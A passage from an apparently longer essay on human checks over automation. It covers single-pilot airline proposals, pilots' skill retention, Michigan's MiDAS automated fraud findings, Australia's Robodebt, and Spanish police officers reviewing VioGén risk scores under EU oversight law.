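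Waking the other pilot takes time too. Grogginess after sleep, known as sleep inertia, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. The trial procedure required pilots to wait before rejoining decisions, but most crews found this hard to do, and several pilots called it unrealistic in an emergency. A sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet leaves 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which a sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask. The lone pilot also could not leave the seat to use the toilet, which healthy pilots do about every two hours on average.

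The clearest example of a missing check came from a simulated medical emergency in the cabin. A pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only when the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. This was one error in a small experiment. In another test, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did normally, but the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started.

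In 2025 EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that one pilot in the cruise is as safe as two. This is a weaker claim than that one pilot would be more dangerous. The manufacturers had told the researchers that new systems would support the lone pilot but had withheld the details, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. Because the manufacturers had to prove equal safety, that uncertainty counted against removing the second pilot. When a company can cut a post on its own authority, uncertainty usually counts against keeping it.

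EASA moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. Its rulemaking now concentrates on "smart cockpit" technology, such as systems that monitor pilots' alertness, which must first be shown to help with two pilots on board. None of the 12 new rulemaking tasks in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* concerns smaller crews. The agency does not expect flights with a single pilot from start to finish within the next decade, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*.

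### The case for and against

Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage the cruise with some extra help, and that pilots could organise their rest better. After the study, Airbus said it still wanted a "well-rested and competent human pilot in command". Pilots would have more chances to sleep, so the argument about rest is plausible, but Rutten and colleagues could not tell whether crews would be less tired.

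Airlines that support the idea have an obvious interest in cutting costs. Long flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turns, and the proposal is meant to reduce how many are needed. Yet the study predicted no financial benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and it found no sign that regulators planned to. In the meantime, airlines would have to pay for new systems, procedures and training.

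Unions regard the plan as cost-cutting. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign against it. "One pilot means no backup," says Sara Nelson, who chairs its aviation section, in ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, argues that two pilots check each other's work, share the workload when something goes wrong and can replace each other. The unions have jobs to protect, and ALPA once made similar arguments for a third crew member whom airlines later dropped, though it conceded in 1981 that better conditions might one day make that person unnecessary. Its case for the second pilot has more support, because independent researchers have looked for substitutes for that pilot's checks and not found adequate ones.

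ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) warns that the pressure to reduce crews continues. The regulator has asked for better evidence, and manufacturers may eventually produce it.

### Two pilots with the same gap in their skills

A second pilot adds little protection if neither pilot can do the work without the computer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and three colleagues tested how well pilots could do that work. They put 16 working airline pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use.

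Some tests measured hand-flying. Pilots followed a programmed route first with the autopilot on, then by hand with a display that showed which control movements to make, and finally by hand with only the basic instruments. Other tests measured the thinking that flying requires. Pilots had to navigate by radio beacons without the route computer, and recognise three instrument failures after the experimenters had secretly disabled the automatic warnings. A second pilot carried out orders but offered no advice.

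The pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well. On the arrival route, they missed 8% of their assigned speeds by more than ten knots on autopilot, and 15% when they flew on basic instruments. The difference was not statistically significant, even though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the aids off. The pilots had more frequent and more serious trouble with keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising failures than with hand-flying. A 1971 experiment also found that manual skills held up better than cognitive skills in pilots who had stopped flying for four months.

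About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with 7% when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Mind-wandering during automated flight was associated with performance on the thinking tasks. Casner suggests that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. The study cannot establish this because it was small and did not test the pilots before they came to rely on automation. The pilots also had no recent practice with radio-beacon navigation, so unfamiliar equipment explains part of the result.

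The silent copilot also limits the study, because a real one would speak up. Even so, two people with the same training and habits can share a weakness. In two of the simulated failures, one pilot's instrument was wrong while others in the cockpit still worked, so comparing them would reveal the fault. In the third, the experimenters blocked the system that measures airspeed, which made every airspeed reading wrong in the same way. This is a common-mode failure, like the one that stopped both British flight-planning systems. The crew can detect the false reading only by working out that it does not fit the engine power and the aircraft's attitude.

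Rules on practice only partly address this. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in their aircraft type within the past 90 days, and European rules set a similar minimum. Pilots also take regular simulator checks that include emergencies. Many airlines let pilots switch off the automation for practice, but few in Casner's group had used that freedom to fly without any aids. The take-off and landing minimum mainly protects hand-flying, the skill that lasted best in the experiment. Simulator checks can cover the other skills if examiners include navigation and diagnosis without the computer's help.

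### Why the second pilot has stayed

A legal minimum of two pilots means no single manager can decide to remove one. It also binds every airline, so none can undercut another by flying with one pilot. Putting the burden of proof on those seeking approval matters as much. US rules require a manufacturer to show that its proposed crew is sufficient, and EASA asked for equal safety before it would consider a change.

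Regulators reversed that burden of proof for some small business jets. In 1984 the FAA began to allow single-pilot flights in some Cessna Citation jets that legally needed two pilots, reasoning that no data specifically showed a loss of safety. This left any doubters to prove harm. The FAA later gave the exemptions to training providers, who approved pilots and then had no further contact with them. From 2024 onwards, a review found problems that included incomplete and falsified records, according to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026). The FAA withdrew or refused to renew 13 of the 14 exemptions in one category, and in September 2026 it ended the practice. Comoglio's *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (2026) put the number of aircraft affected at about 1,250.

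The FAA also found that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of similar single-pilot Cessnas certified under different rules. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing pilot, because it counts accidents per aircraft rather than per hour flown and does not compare the same jets with one pilot and with two. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that business-aviation and owners' groups have asked for the underlying data. *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by October the head of the FAA was supporting a search for another route to single-pilot approval.

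Recurrent tests and published accident inquiries also help keep the backup working, because they can show when a crew's skills or procedures fall short. But inquiries help only if investigators ask the right questions. When the 1981 task force read the files on the 74 crew-related accidents, it found that investigators had not considered crew size in any of them.

Rutten and colleagues listed the types of expense a second pilot involves but gave no sums, so nobody can weigh the cost against the risk as NERL did for its manual fallback. Few of the other organisations examined so far had comparable protection, although US law requires reactor operators to keep in practice. Investigators published full accounts of the Uber crash and the British flight-planning failure, but no law fixed the number of people in the test car or at the manual terminals. No effective rule made AccComp's accountants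 keep up their skills.

Aviation gave up one human backup, the flight engineer, after automation had taken over much of the job and a public inquiry had found no measurable loss of safety. Airlines have also openly delegated routine flying to the autopilot, while the captain keeps command. The proposal to leave one pilot alone at the controls during cruise would extend that delegation. Rutten and colleagues assumed that such aircraft would avoid collisions and begin emergency descents automatically. Regulators would have to approve those functions in advance. For now, EASA can refuse the change, and either pilot can disconnect the autopilot on any flight, but only if one of them notices that something is wrong.

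## Michigan's unemployment agency: a deliberate handover

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), find people guilty of unemployment fraud, set their penalties and start collecting the money. Michigan's officials wanted automatic decisions and paid for a system to make them, whereas at AccComp and Uber real authority shifted without anyone deciding that it should.

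### From a discrepancy to a seized tax refund

Five people whom the agency had accused sued the officials and contractors responsible. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in a December 2020 ruling in their case, *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government*. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' records. When they didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, which the claimant had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post. If no answer arrived, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had knowingly deceived the agency.

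Answering the questions did not always help claimants, because some of the multiple-choice options led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the claimant denied any intent to deceive. The program had no way to assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed chains of questions and outcomes, and usually ran them at night. It then sent notices demanding repayment and a penalty of up to four times the overpaid benefits. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it sent a further demand and had the tax authorities intercept the claimant's refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages.

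Some of the discrepancies were false. When the agency lacked weekly figures, it spread a quarter's earnings evenly over 13 weeks. Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015) describes a woman who began a job on 14 February 2014. According to her lawyer, the system had spread her pay back to 1 January, so she appeared to have earned money before she started work. The agency demanded that she repay about $2,200 in benefits and pay $9,000 in penalties, but a judge dismissed the fraud claim.

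### Why the agency wanted automatic decisions

The agency was under pressure to be stricter. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reports that the state auditor general put the cost of missed overpayments and fraud at $260 million. Michigan also owed the federal government almost $4 billion for benefits paid during the recession. According to Bridge Michigan, auditors thought the agency's staff were too hesitant to accuse claimants, and the state's 2010 request for bids prioritised cutting operating costs.

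Most overpayments were not fraud. Metro Times cites federal estimates that Michigan overpaid $266.4 million in 2009, of which the legislature's fiscal analysts attributed only $25.9 million to fraud. If the number of cases was proportional to the money, a program that labelled every overpayment as fraud would have been wrong about nine times in ten. Michigan officials could have calculated this before they bought the system.

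CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised the agency, also wanted staff to be more willing to find fraud, but it proposed that the program only recommend decisions for an examiner to review. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree, so agreeing would have been easier, much as it is for the busy supervisor in the overload model. The agency rejected even this limited check. It also removed the old questionnaire's warning that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding, although CSG had advised making the consequences clearer.

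The software company FAST Enterprises built MiDAS, but the agency supplied the logic trees and had sole control over them. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw, 2023), a federal appeals court found that the agency had wanted to automate as much of the claims process as possible. The state's own technology department described the system as designed to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

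The agency therefore handed over these decisions deliberately, though it may not have been entitled to. In November 2015 the US Department of Labor formally concluded that automatic fraud findings broke federal regulations. Agency officials replied that they had found no such limit in the rules.

### What human involvement added

The agency flagged 53,633 fraud cases during the period, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. It first reviewed 22,427 of them, overturning 20,965 findings and upholding 1,462, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The widely quoted 93% error rate comes from this first review, which covered less than half of the flagged cases.

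The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published a fuller count in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). By then the unemployment agency had reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone, full review | 40,195 | 85% |
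| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

If the full review included all the cases from the first review, the agency reversed about 74% of the computer-only findings it had not looked at before. Across both kinds of case, it reversed roughly 44,000 findings, or 70%. In most of the reversed cases, claimants had still received money they were not entitled to, but they had not intended to commit fraud.

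The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that people caught some errors, but the comparison cannot show how many because MiDAS did not refer cases to investigators at random. Those cases may have had stronger evidence from the start. Even if investigators had handled all 40,195 computer-only cases with the same 44% reversal rate, about 17,700 findings would still have been wrong.

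Their record was poor partly because staff applied the same logic trees as the program. An examiner who had to treat silence as fraud would reach the same answer as MiDAS, but more slowly. Like the standby computer in Britain's flight-planning system, the examiners did not provide an independent check.

The court's account of Michelle Davison's case illustrates the problem. Employees' names appear beside almost every step in her file. Davison said the agency had sent its questionnaire to an old address. It did not send another after she gave it her new address, but it still found her guilty of fraud. She won a late appeal in 2017.

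In other files, it is hard to tell whether a person decided anything. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the log lists the final steps under "batch", the label for automatic processing, and shows them happening within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An employee had opened the cases, but the program seems to have decided them.

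### Layoffs a year before the launch

Accounts of MiDAS often link it to the loss of a third of the agency's staff. Metro Times wrote that the launch coincided with that reduction. Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), listed removing more than 400 workers among the system's goals. News reports from 2012 give a different order of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Michigan requests bids for a new system |
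| August 2011 | The state signs the contract with FAST |
| August to October 2012 | The agency lays off 432 people |
| October 2013 | MiDAS starts issuing fraud findings |
| August 2015 | The agency stops automatic fraud findings |

In August 2012 the agency had about 1,200 workers, including temporary staff hired for the recession, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan unemployment workers to be laid off* (2012). The following month, the Associated Press' *State unemployment office laying off workers* (2012) reported that the layoffs covered 177 temporary and 255 permanent employees and left about 800. They were expected to save $35 million a year.

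Officials blamed the layoffs on federal funding, which had fallen as claims halved from their 2009 level. About half of US states were facing similar reductions, according to CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012), so Michigan would probably have laid people off even without MiDAS. But officials also said that technology and online services would streamline the work, so they may have cut more jobs because they expected the new system to help.

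A second reduction came closer to the launch. The 2013–14 budget removed more positions from the agency, again because of lower federal grants, according to a Michigan House of Representatives budget summary. Bridge Michigan reports that this cut was more than 500 staff. That figure may overlap with the earlier one, because a budget can remove posts already left vacant by layoffs.

The state asked for the system two years before the 2012 layoffs and signed the contract a year before them, so a shortage of reviewers cannot have caused the decision to automate. The layoffs could still have made the results worse by leaving fewer people to examine cases or notice a pattern. In September 2014 CSG reported that tasks inherited from the old computer made up 33% of the agency's workload and that it expected the backlog to continue. No study has separated the effect of the layoffs from that of the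 fraud rules.

### Why appeals did not stop the errors

An accused person could ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge, an official outside the agency who hears disputes over benefits. This check worked well when judges heard the cases. According to the auditor general, the Associated Press reported, judges upheld only 8% of computer-made fraud findings on appeal, dismissed 64% and sent 22% back to the agency.

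During the two years, appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases, about one in 14, and nobody appealed in the other 62,784.

Many people did not know they had a decision to appeal. MiDAS looked for discrepancies in claims going back to 2007, and the agency sent many notices to addresses people had left years before, according to Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* (2024). It posted others to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked. Some people first learned of the accusation when they lost a tax refund or part of their wages, the lawyer Steve Gray told Michigan Public (2015). By then the 30-day appeal deadline had usually passed. The agency could accept a late appeal for good cause, but it did not mention this in the notices.

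Claimants accused of fraud also lost access to the free advocate that Michigan otherwise provided, according to Metro Times. Those who appealed joined a queue of cases of all kinds, which peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

Each successful appeal cleared only one person, and MiDAS continued to apply the same rules to everyone else. It did so for another 15 months after 29 April 2014, when a judge blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system" for an accusation against a landscaping worker, and the agency's representative conceded that the worker had committed no fraud. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes several such rulings. In some cases, MiDAS could not read documents that claimants had faxed because the agency stored them in another system.

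MiDAS looked successful because of the money it brought in. Michigan recovered $63 million in overpayments in the first quarter it used the system, twice as much as the quarter before. The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. Money from false accusations counted toward these totals until the accusations were overturned, so managers could not tell from the figures that the system was making mistakes.

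### Who could have stopped it

Sharon Moffett-Massey became the agency's director in April 2014 and, as director, had the power to change or switch off any part of MiDAS. Her name appeared on the questionnaires and fraud notices under the words "authorized by". According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, she received updates on the system at least every two weeks but testified that she had been unaware of any serious problem.

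People below her had fewer options. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that his recommendations "went unheeded". It is unclear whether he gave this advice to Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both. The head of the unit that collected overpayments had no power to stop collections. When people phoned that unit to dispute an accusation, its staff told them to hang up and call a different number.

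In August 2015, after staff warned Moffett-Massey that the program was finding fraud too often, she had the automatic findings switched off. Employees took over the decisions, and the agency kept using the rest of MiDAS. Unlike AccComp, which struggled without its software, Michigan's agency could remove the program's authority with a single instruction, but its leaders waited nearly two years to do so.

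### Refunds, a new law and a new system

In December 2016 the legislature passed a bill that made human review a legal requirement. The law bars the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer identified discrepancies. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to halt collections from people accused during the automatic period until staff had individually reviewed their cases, the Associated Press reported. Moffett-Massey lost her post the same month. By August the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Legislators later cut the maximum penalty from four times the overpayment to an equal amount.

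Compensation for the wider harm took longer. Some of the accused had gone bankrupt or lost their homes. In January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in the Bauserman case (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Kohl wrote that year that the agency was still taking wages from some people who had missed the deadline to appeal.

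The officials themselves escaped liability in the federal case. In 2019 the appeals court let the lawsuit proceed on the claim that the agency cut off benefits without notice or a hearing. By 2023 only four plaintiffs remained, and evidence showed that the agency had sent each of them notices months or years before it took any money. The court gave Moffett-Massey and Geskey immunity because it found that no earlier case had clearly established that these procedures were unlawful. It did not decide whether the notices violated the Constitution.

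Requiring human review also exposed how few reviewers the agency had. When the pandemic began in 2020, its computer system flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims for possible fraud, which froze payments for weeks or months. In April the state resolved only 20% of eligibility disputes within three weeks, compared with 74% over the previous five years. Staff could now stop a false accusation, but an innocent claimant might wait months for a review. Requiring people to make the decisions is of limited use without enough staff, and it does not ensure that they will disagree with the computer, as Spain's experience with police risk scores also suggests.

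The agency had meanwhile come to depend on MiDAS for its ordinary work. Gray, who had exposed the false accusations as a lawyer and became the agency's director in 2019, wanted an overhaul but admitted in 2020 that the state was not ready to replace FAST. In 2023 the agency told auditors that the ageing system and its dependence on a vendor had limited the changes it could make (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023). By then it had hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement, as it announced in *New modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023), and it aimed to have the new system working by 2025.

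### Australia's Robodebt

Australia adopted a similar method for recovering welfare payments. Its Robodebt scheme spread people's annual income evenly across fortnights and treated any mismatch with what they had reported as a possible debt, which they then had to disprove. Charette reported that more than 20% of the scheme's letters were wrong or demanded far too much, while the government insisted the system was working as intended.

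A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that officers had previously requested pay records from employers when income figures did not match, and that the scheme shifted this work to benefit recipients. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income this way did not comply with the law. As in Michigan, officials removed a check because it was slow and expensive, despite internal objections.

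### Lost judgement and lost staff

The most important human backup in Michigan was the examiner's judgement about whether a claimant had meant to deceive. Auditors and consultants saw staff's reluctance to accuse people as a weakness, and the agency replaced the examiners' judgement with a rule. Rehiring all 432 people would not have restored that judgement if they had to follow the same logic trees.

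The case counts against the claim that organisations hand authority to machines because they have lost their human backups. Michigan's officials chose to hand over authority before the largest known layoffs, for reasons of cost and strictness. The claim is more useful for explaining why the harm lasted so long. Appeals were the only check that did not use the agency's logic trees, and judges rejected most of the findings they saw, but the agency's notices and deadlines kept most cases from reaching them.

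## Spain's police risk scores: officers who may overrule but seldom do

Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate how likely a man is to attack his current or former partner again after someone reports him. The system has had a human reviewer for years, a step that Michigan's legislature made compulsory after the state had used a computer to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. The officer making the assessment may raise the risk level VioGén assigns but, according to Spanish officials, does so only about one time in twenty.

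VioGén began in July 2007 and covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025, police had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), the current rules from the interior ministry's security department.

### From questionnaire to protection

An officer interviews the woman, looks for other evidence and fills in a standard questionnaire. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, describes a version with 35 questions on matters such as weapons, jealousy and whether threats have escalated in the past six months. The program scores the answers, giving more points for stronger warning signs, and converts the total into a risk level. In one earlier version, a total above 9.353 moved a case from negligible to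 low risk, and a total above 21.886 moved it to medium. The designers based that version largely on a study that followed 3,907 women for about six months to see who reported another attack.

Under the 2025 rules, the police must provide certain protection at each level of risk, in addition to the measures for the levels below it.

| Level | Main police protection | Next routine assessment |
|---|---|---|
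| Low | Safety advice, emergency numbers, contact by phone or in person | Within 60 days if a court order is in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Occasional checks at her home, workplace and children's school | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements; request for an electronic tracking device | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent police protection; intensive monitoring of the man | Within 72 hours |

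The ministry put a new version, VioGén-2, into service in October 2024. New rules that took effect in mid-2025 abolished the lowest level, "no apreciado" (no risk detected), because some women at that level had later suffered serious attacks. That level covered 45% of active cases at the end of 2021. Such cases now count as low risk. The change removes a misleading label but does not by itself send police to more women's homes, because home checks start at medium risk.

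Officers can still only raise scores, as under the old rules. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad also states that the system does not use machine learning and that its thresholds do not shift as it runs. Eticas's audit found that the designers had set the thresholds partly to match the protection that police could afford, and concluded that the system gives only as many extreme scores as there is money for. If the thresholds are fixed, a budget cut would not automatically lower anyone's score. But the shortage of police still affects a woman's risk level before any officer reviews her case, because the designers took it into account when they set the thresholds.

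### What the 95% figure measures

The ministry refused Eticas access to its data, so the auditors worked from public records, interviewed 31 women who had gone through the system, and surveyed seven lawyers. They took their most quoted figure, that officers keep the score in 95% of cases, from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, which is five years older than the questionnaire they examined. Officials gave about the same figure to the New York Times for *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which The Star reprinted. Neither the audit nor the article breaks the figure down by level of risk or by the officer's training.

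The 95% figure overstates agreement, because officers who think a score is too high cannot lower it and so appear to agree. The 5% of scores that officers raised may also matter more than it seems. Only about 13% of active cases were at medium risk or above at the end of 2021. If every raised score had moved a case into that group from below, officers would have put more than a third of the cases there. The real share must be smaller, since some changes only moved a case from negligible to low.

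Officers may keep most scores because the scores are good. The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after an assessment, and found that 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk. About 87% of active cases were at those two levels in 2021, so by a rough calculation, women with higher scores were about five times as likely to be killed, even though they received more protection. The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner. Madrid's regional government reported that three of the last four women killed there since October 2025 had low ratings, and it called for a review of the questionnaires. Four deaths are too few to judge the new version, especially as most women in the system have a low rating.

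According to government figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of the fall is due to VioGén. Killings are much harder to predict than repeat attacks. The developers reported that a scale added in 2019 to detect potentially deadly cases identified 84% of them but also flagged 40% of the others. About 0.03% of the women in the system have been killed. At those rates, about one flagged woman in 1,600 would be killed. An attentive officer might do little better, so the deaths are weak evidence about how well officers review the scores.

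Officers may also lack the time or training to disagree. In the New York Times report, a commander in Seville said that about 20 new cases arrive there every day, and a police union said that some officers are each responsible for more than 100 women. Eticas counted 27,000 officers involved in monitoring cases, of whom only 2,000 specialised in this kind of violence. It also cited an observation that officers relied more on the scores when the pandemic increased their workload, but had no data on how this affected women's protection.

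Some officers may no longer form their own view. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that some "blindly rely" on the result, though it describes the system's performance as reasonable. Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband had beaten her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. She won a restraining order a few days later, but her husband largely ignored it, according to family and friends. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, the lawyer told him that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed her seven weeks after the assessment. Her case is a clear example of deference to the score, but it doesn't show how common such deference is, because journalists chose it for how it ended.

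### Why an agreement rate cannot separate the explanations

In an invented example, three police regions each handle 1,000 cases and keep 95% of the scores. In the first, the tool is good and officers check it carefully. In the second, the tool is worse and officers have time to examine only one case in four. In the third, the tool is as poor as the second region's, and officers have no view of their own but raise 50 scores at random because their managers expect some caution.

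| Region | Scores that are too low | Correctly raised | Needlessly raised | Errors missed | Scores kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful officers | 50 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 95% |
| Poor tool, too little time | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 | 95% |
| Poor tool, no independent view | 200 | 10 | 40 | 190 | 95% |

A ministry that looked only at the last column would treat all three regions alike, but the second needs more officers and the third needs officers who can assess risk themselves. As noted earlier, it is hard to tell whether reviewers accept a system's output because checking takes too much effort or because their trust is justified. They may also accept it because they have no judgement of their own to add.

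One way to tell the regions apart is to have officers record their own estimate before they see the score. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, recommended this order to the New York Times. If an officer writes "medium", sees "low" and then accepts "low", the record shows that the officer deferred. Deferring is sometimes right, since people in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues described earlier trusted their own judgement too much. The first estimate shows whether the officer had an independent view, but not whether that view was better than the score.

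Trainers could also give officers practice cases with deliberately wrong scores. In the example, officers working under their usual time pressure would catch 90% of these errors in the first region, 25% in the second and 5% in the third. Repeating the test with plenty of time would show whether time pressure was the problem. Results would improve sharply in the second region and hardly at all in the third. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) describes a similar test, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were much less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

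Outcomes in real cases would help show whether officers' overrides add useful information. If they do, women whose scores officers raised should face more danger than other women who started with the same score. But a higher score also brings more protection, which may prevent the attack that would have proved the officer right. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by also looking at threats and breaches of restraining orders, which protection may not prevent as effectively.

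The ministry is well placed to make this last comparison, because it would have about 350,000 overrides to study if officers changed 5% of scores throughout VioGén's history. But it declined to give the New York Times the scores of the 247 women killed after an assessment, and has refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

### What European law requires of a reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. An organisation cannot avoid the rule just by having someone sign the result. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant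 data.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU widened the reach of Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a person makes the final choice.

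A police force that keeps 95% of its scores appears to draw strongly on them, but a court would need to know how officers reach their decisions, because even the careful officers in the invented example keep 95%. Police data also come under different rules. According to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, VioGén-2 must follow Spain's Organic Law 7/2021 on police and criminal data, and the GDPR only where it applies. The Spanish law implements an EU directive with a similar limit on purely automated decisions, but a court would have to decide how far the SCHUFA reasoning applies to it.

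The EU's AI Act is more detailed. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps police assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. That describes VioGén's purpose, although lawyers could dispute whether a fixed points system without machine learning counts as AI. If it does, the ban on lowering a score may conflict with Article 14, because an officer cannot fully reverse an output that is too high.

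The original AI Act set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone the date for this group of systems to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems that were already in use comply. VioGén-2 has been running since 2024, so the 2030 deadline probably applies to it.

### Whether such rules help

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules like these can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) compares 41 policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The research suggests that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they often accept bad advice and reject good advice. Green also argues that a human reviewer makes a flawed system look acceptable, so officials can adopt a system they could not otherwise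 defend and blame the reviewer when it fails. He proposes instead that agencies show that an algorithm suits the task and that their form of oversight works, and submit this evidence to public review before using the system.

Eticas notes that a 2015 Spanish administrative law requires supervision and audits for fully automated government actions, but not for those in which a person takes part. VioGén therefore falls outside these requirements because an officer has a formal role, even if the officer almost never intervenes. Eticas argued that a system whose scores officers keep 95% of the time should have independent audits anyway. The EDPS, writing about oversight in general, similarly suggests that organisations should treat a system as automated, and protect people accordingly, if their staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

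In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price agree that a badly placed human can make matters worse. As the EDPS quotes them, a combined system can "foster the worst of both worlds", for example when slow people hold up a fast program and its rigidity stops them from making informed decisions. But they treat this as a design problem. They argue that lawmakers should specify the person's role, such as correcting errors, taking responsibility or treating people with dignity, and then regulate the person and the machine as one system. A reviewer who corrects errors needs time and separate information, while one who explains decisions needs other skills.

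In VioGén, the same officer interviews the woman, answers the questionnaire, reviews the score and starts protection measures. This role could be redesigned, because the officer often knows things that do not fit the questionnaire and, unlike Uber's driver, does not have to decide within seconds. The 2025 rules require an assessment before the woman leaves the police station, but allow up to 72 hours to revise it as information comes in. A second officer could use that time to make a separate estimate without seeing the first result. The ministry would still need the evidence Green demands, and could get it by testing the arrangement with planted errors before adopting it nationally.

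Part of the disagreement arises because people use "oversight" to mean different things. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), Manheim and Homewood define control as the operational means of preventing a failure, before or while a system acts. They use "oversight" for work that either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and that finds failures, repairs harm or gives people a reason to do better. Oversight can prevent a failure only if it leads to some form of control. They add that a person whose job is to approve a computed decision gives an essentially automated process "a veneer of human oversight".

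An officer exercises control by raising a woman's risk score before she goes home. Oversight, such as an inquiry after a woman's death, can help other women only if the ministry changes the questionnaire or the way officers use it. VioGén has some oversight, since a board meets regularly to evaluate fatal cases, according to the Ministry of the Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence*. Outside scrutiny is weaker. *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain*, a university assessment, devotes an annex to the difficulty of obtaining VioGén's data. Better inquiries could show that overworked officers need more time, but would not give it to them.

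### A second opinion that was never separate

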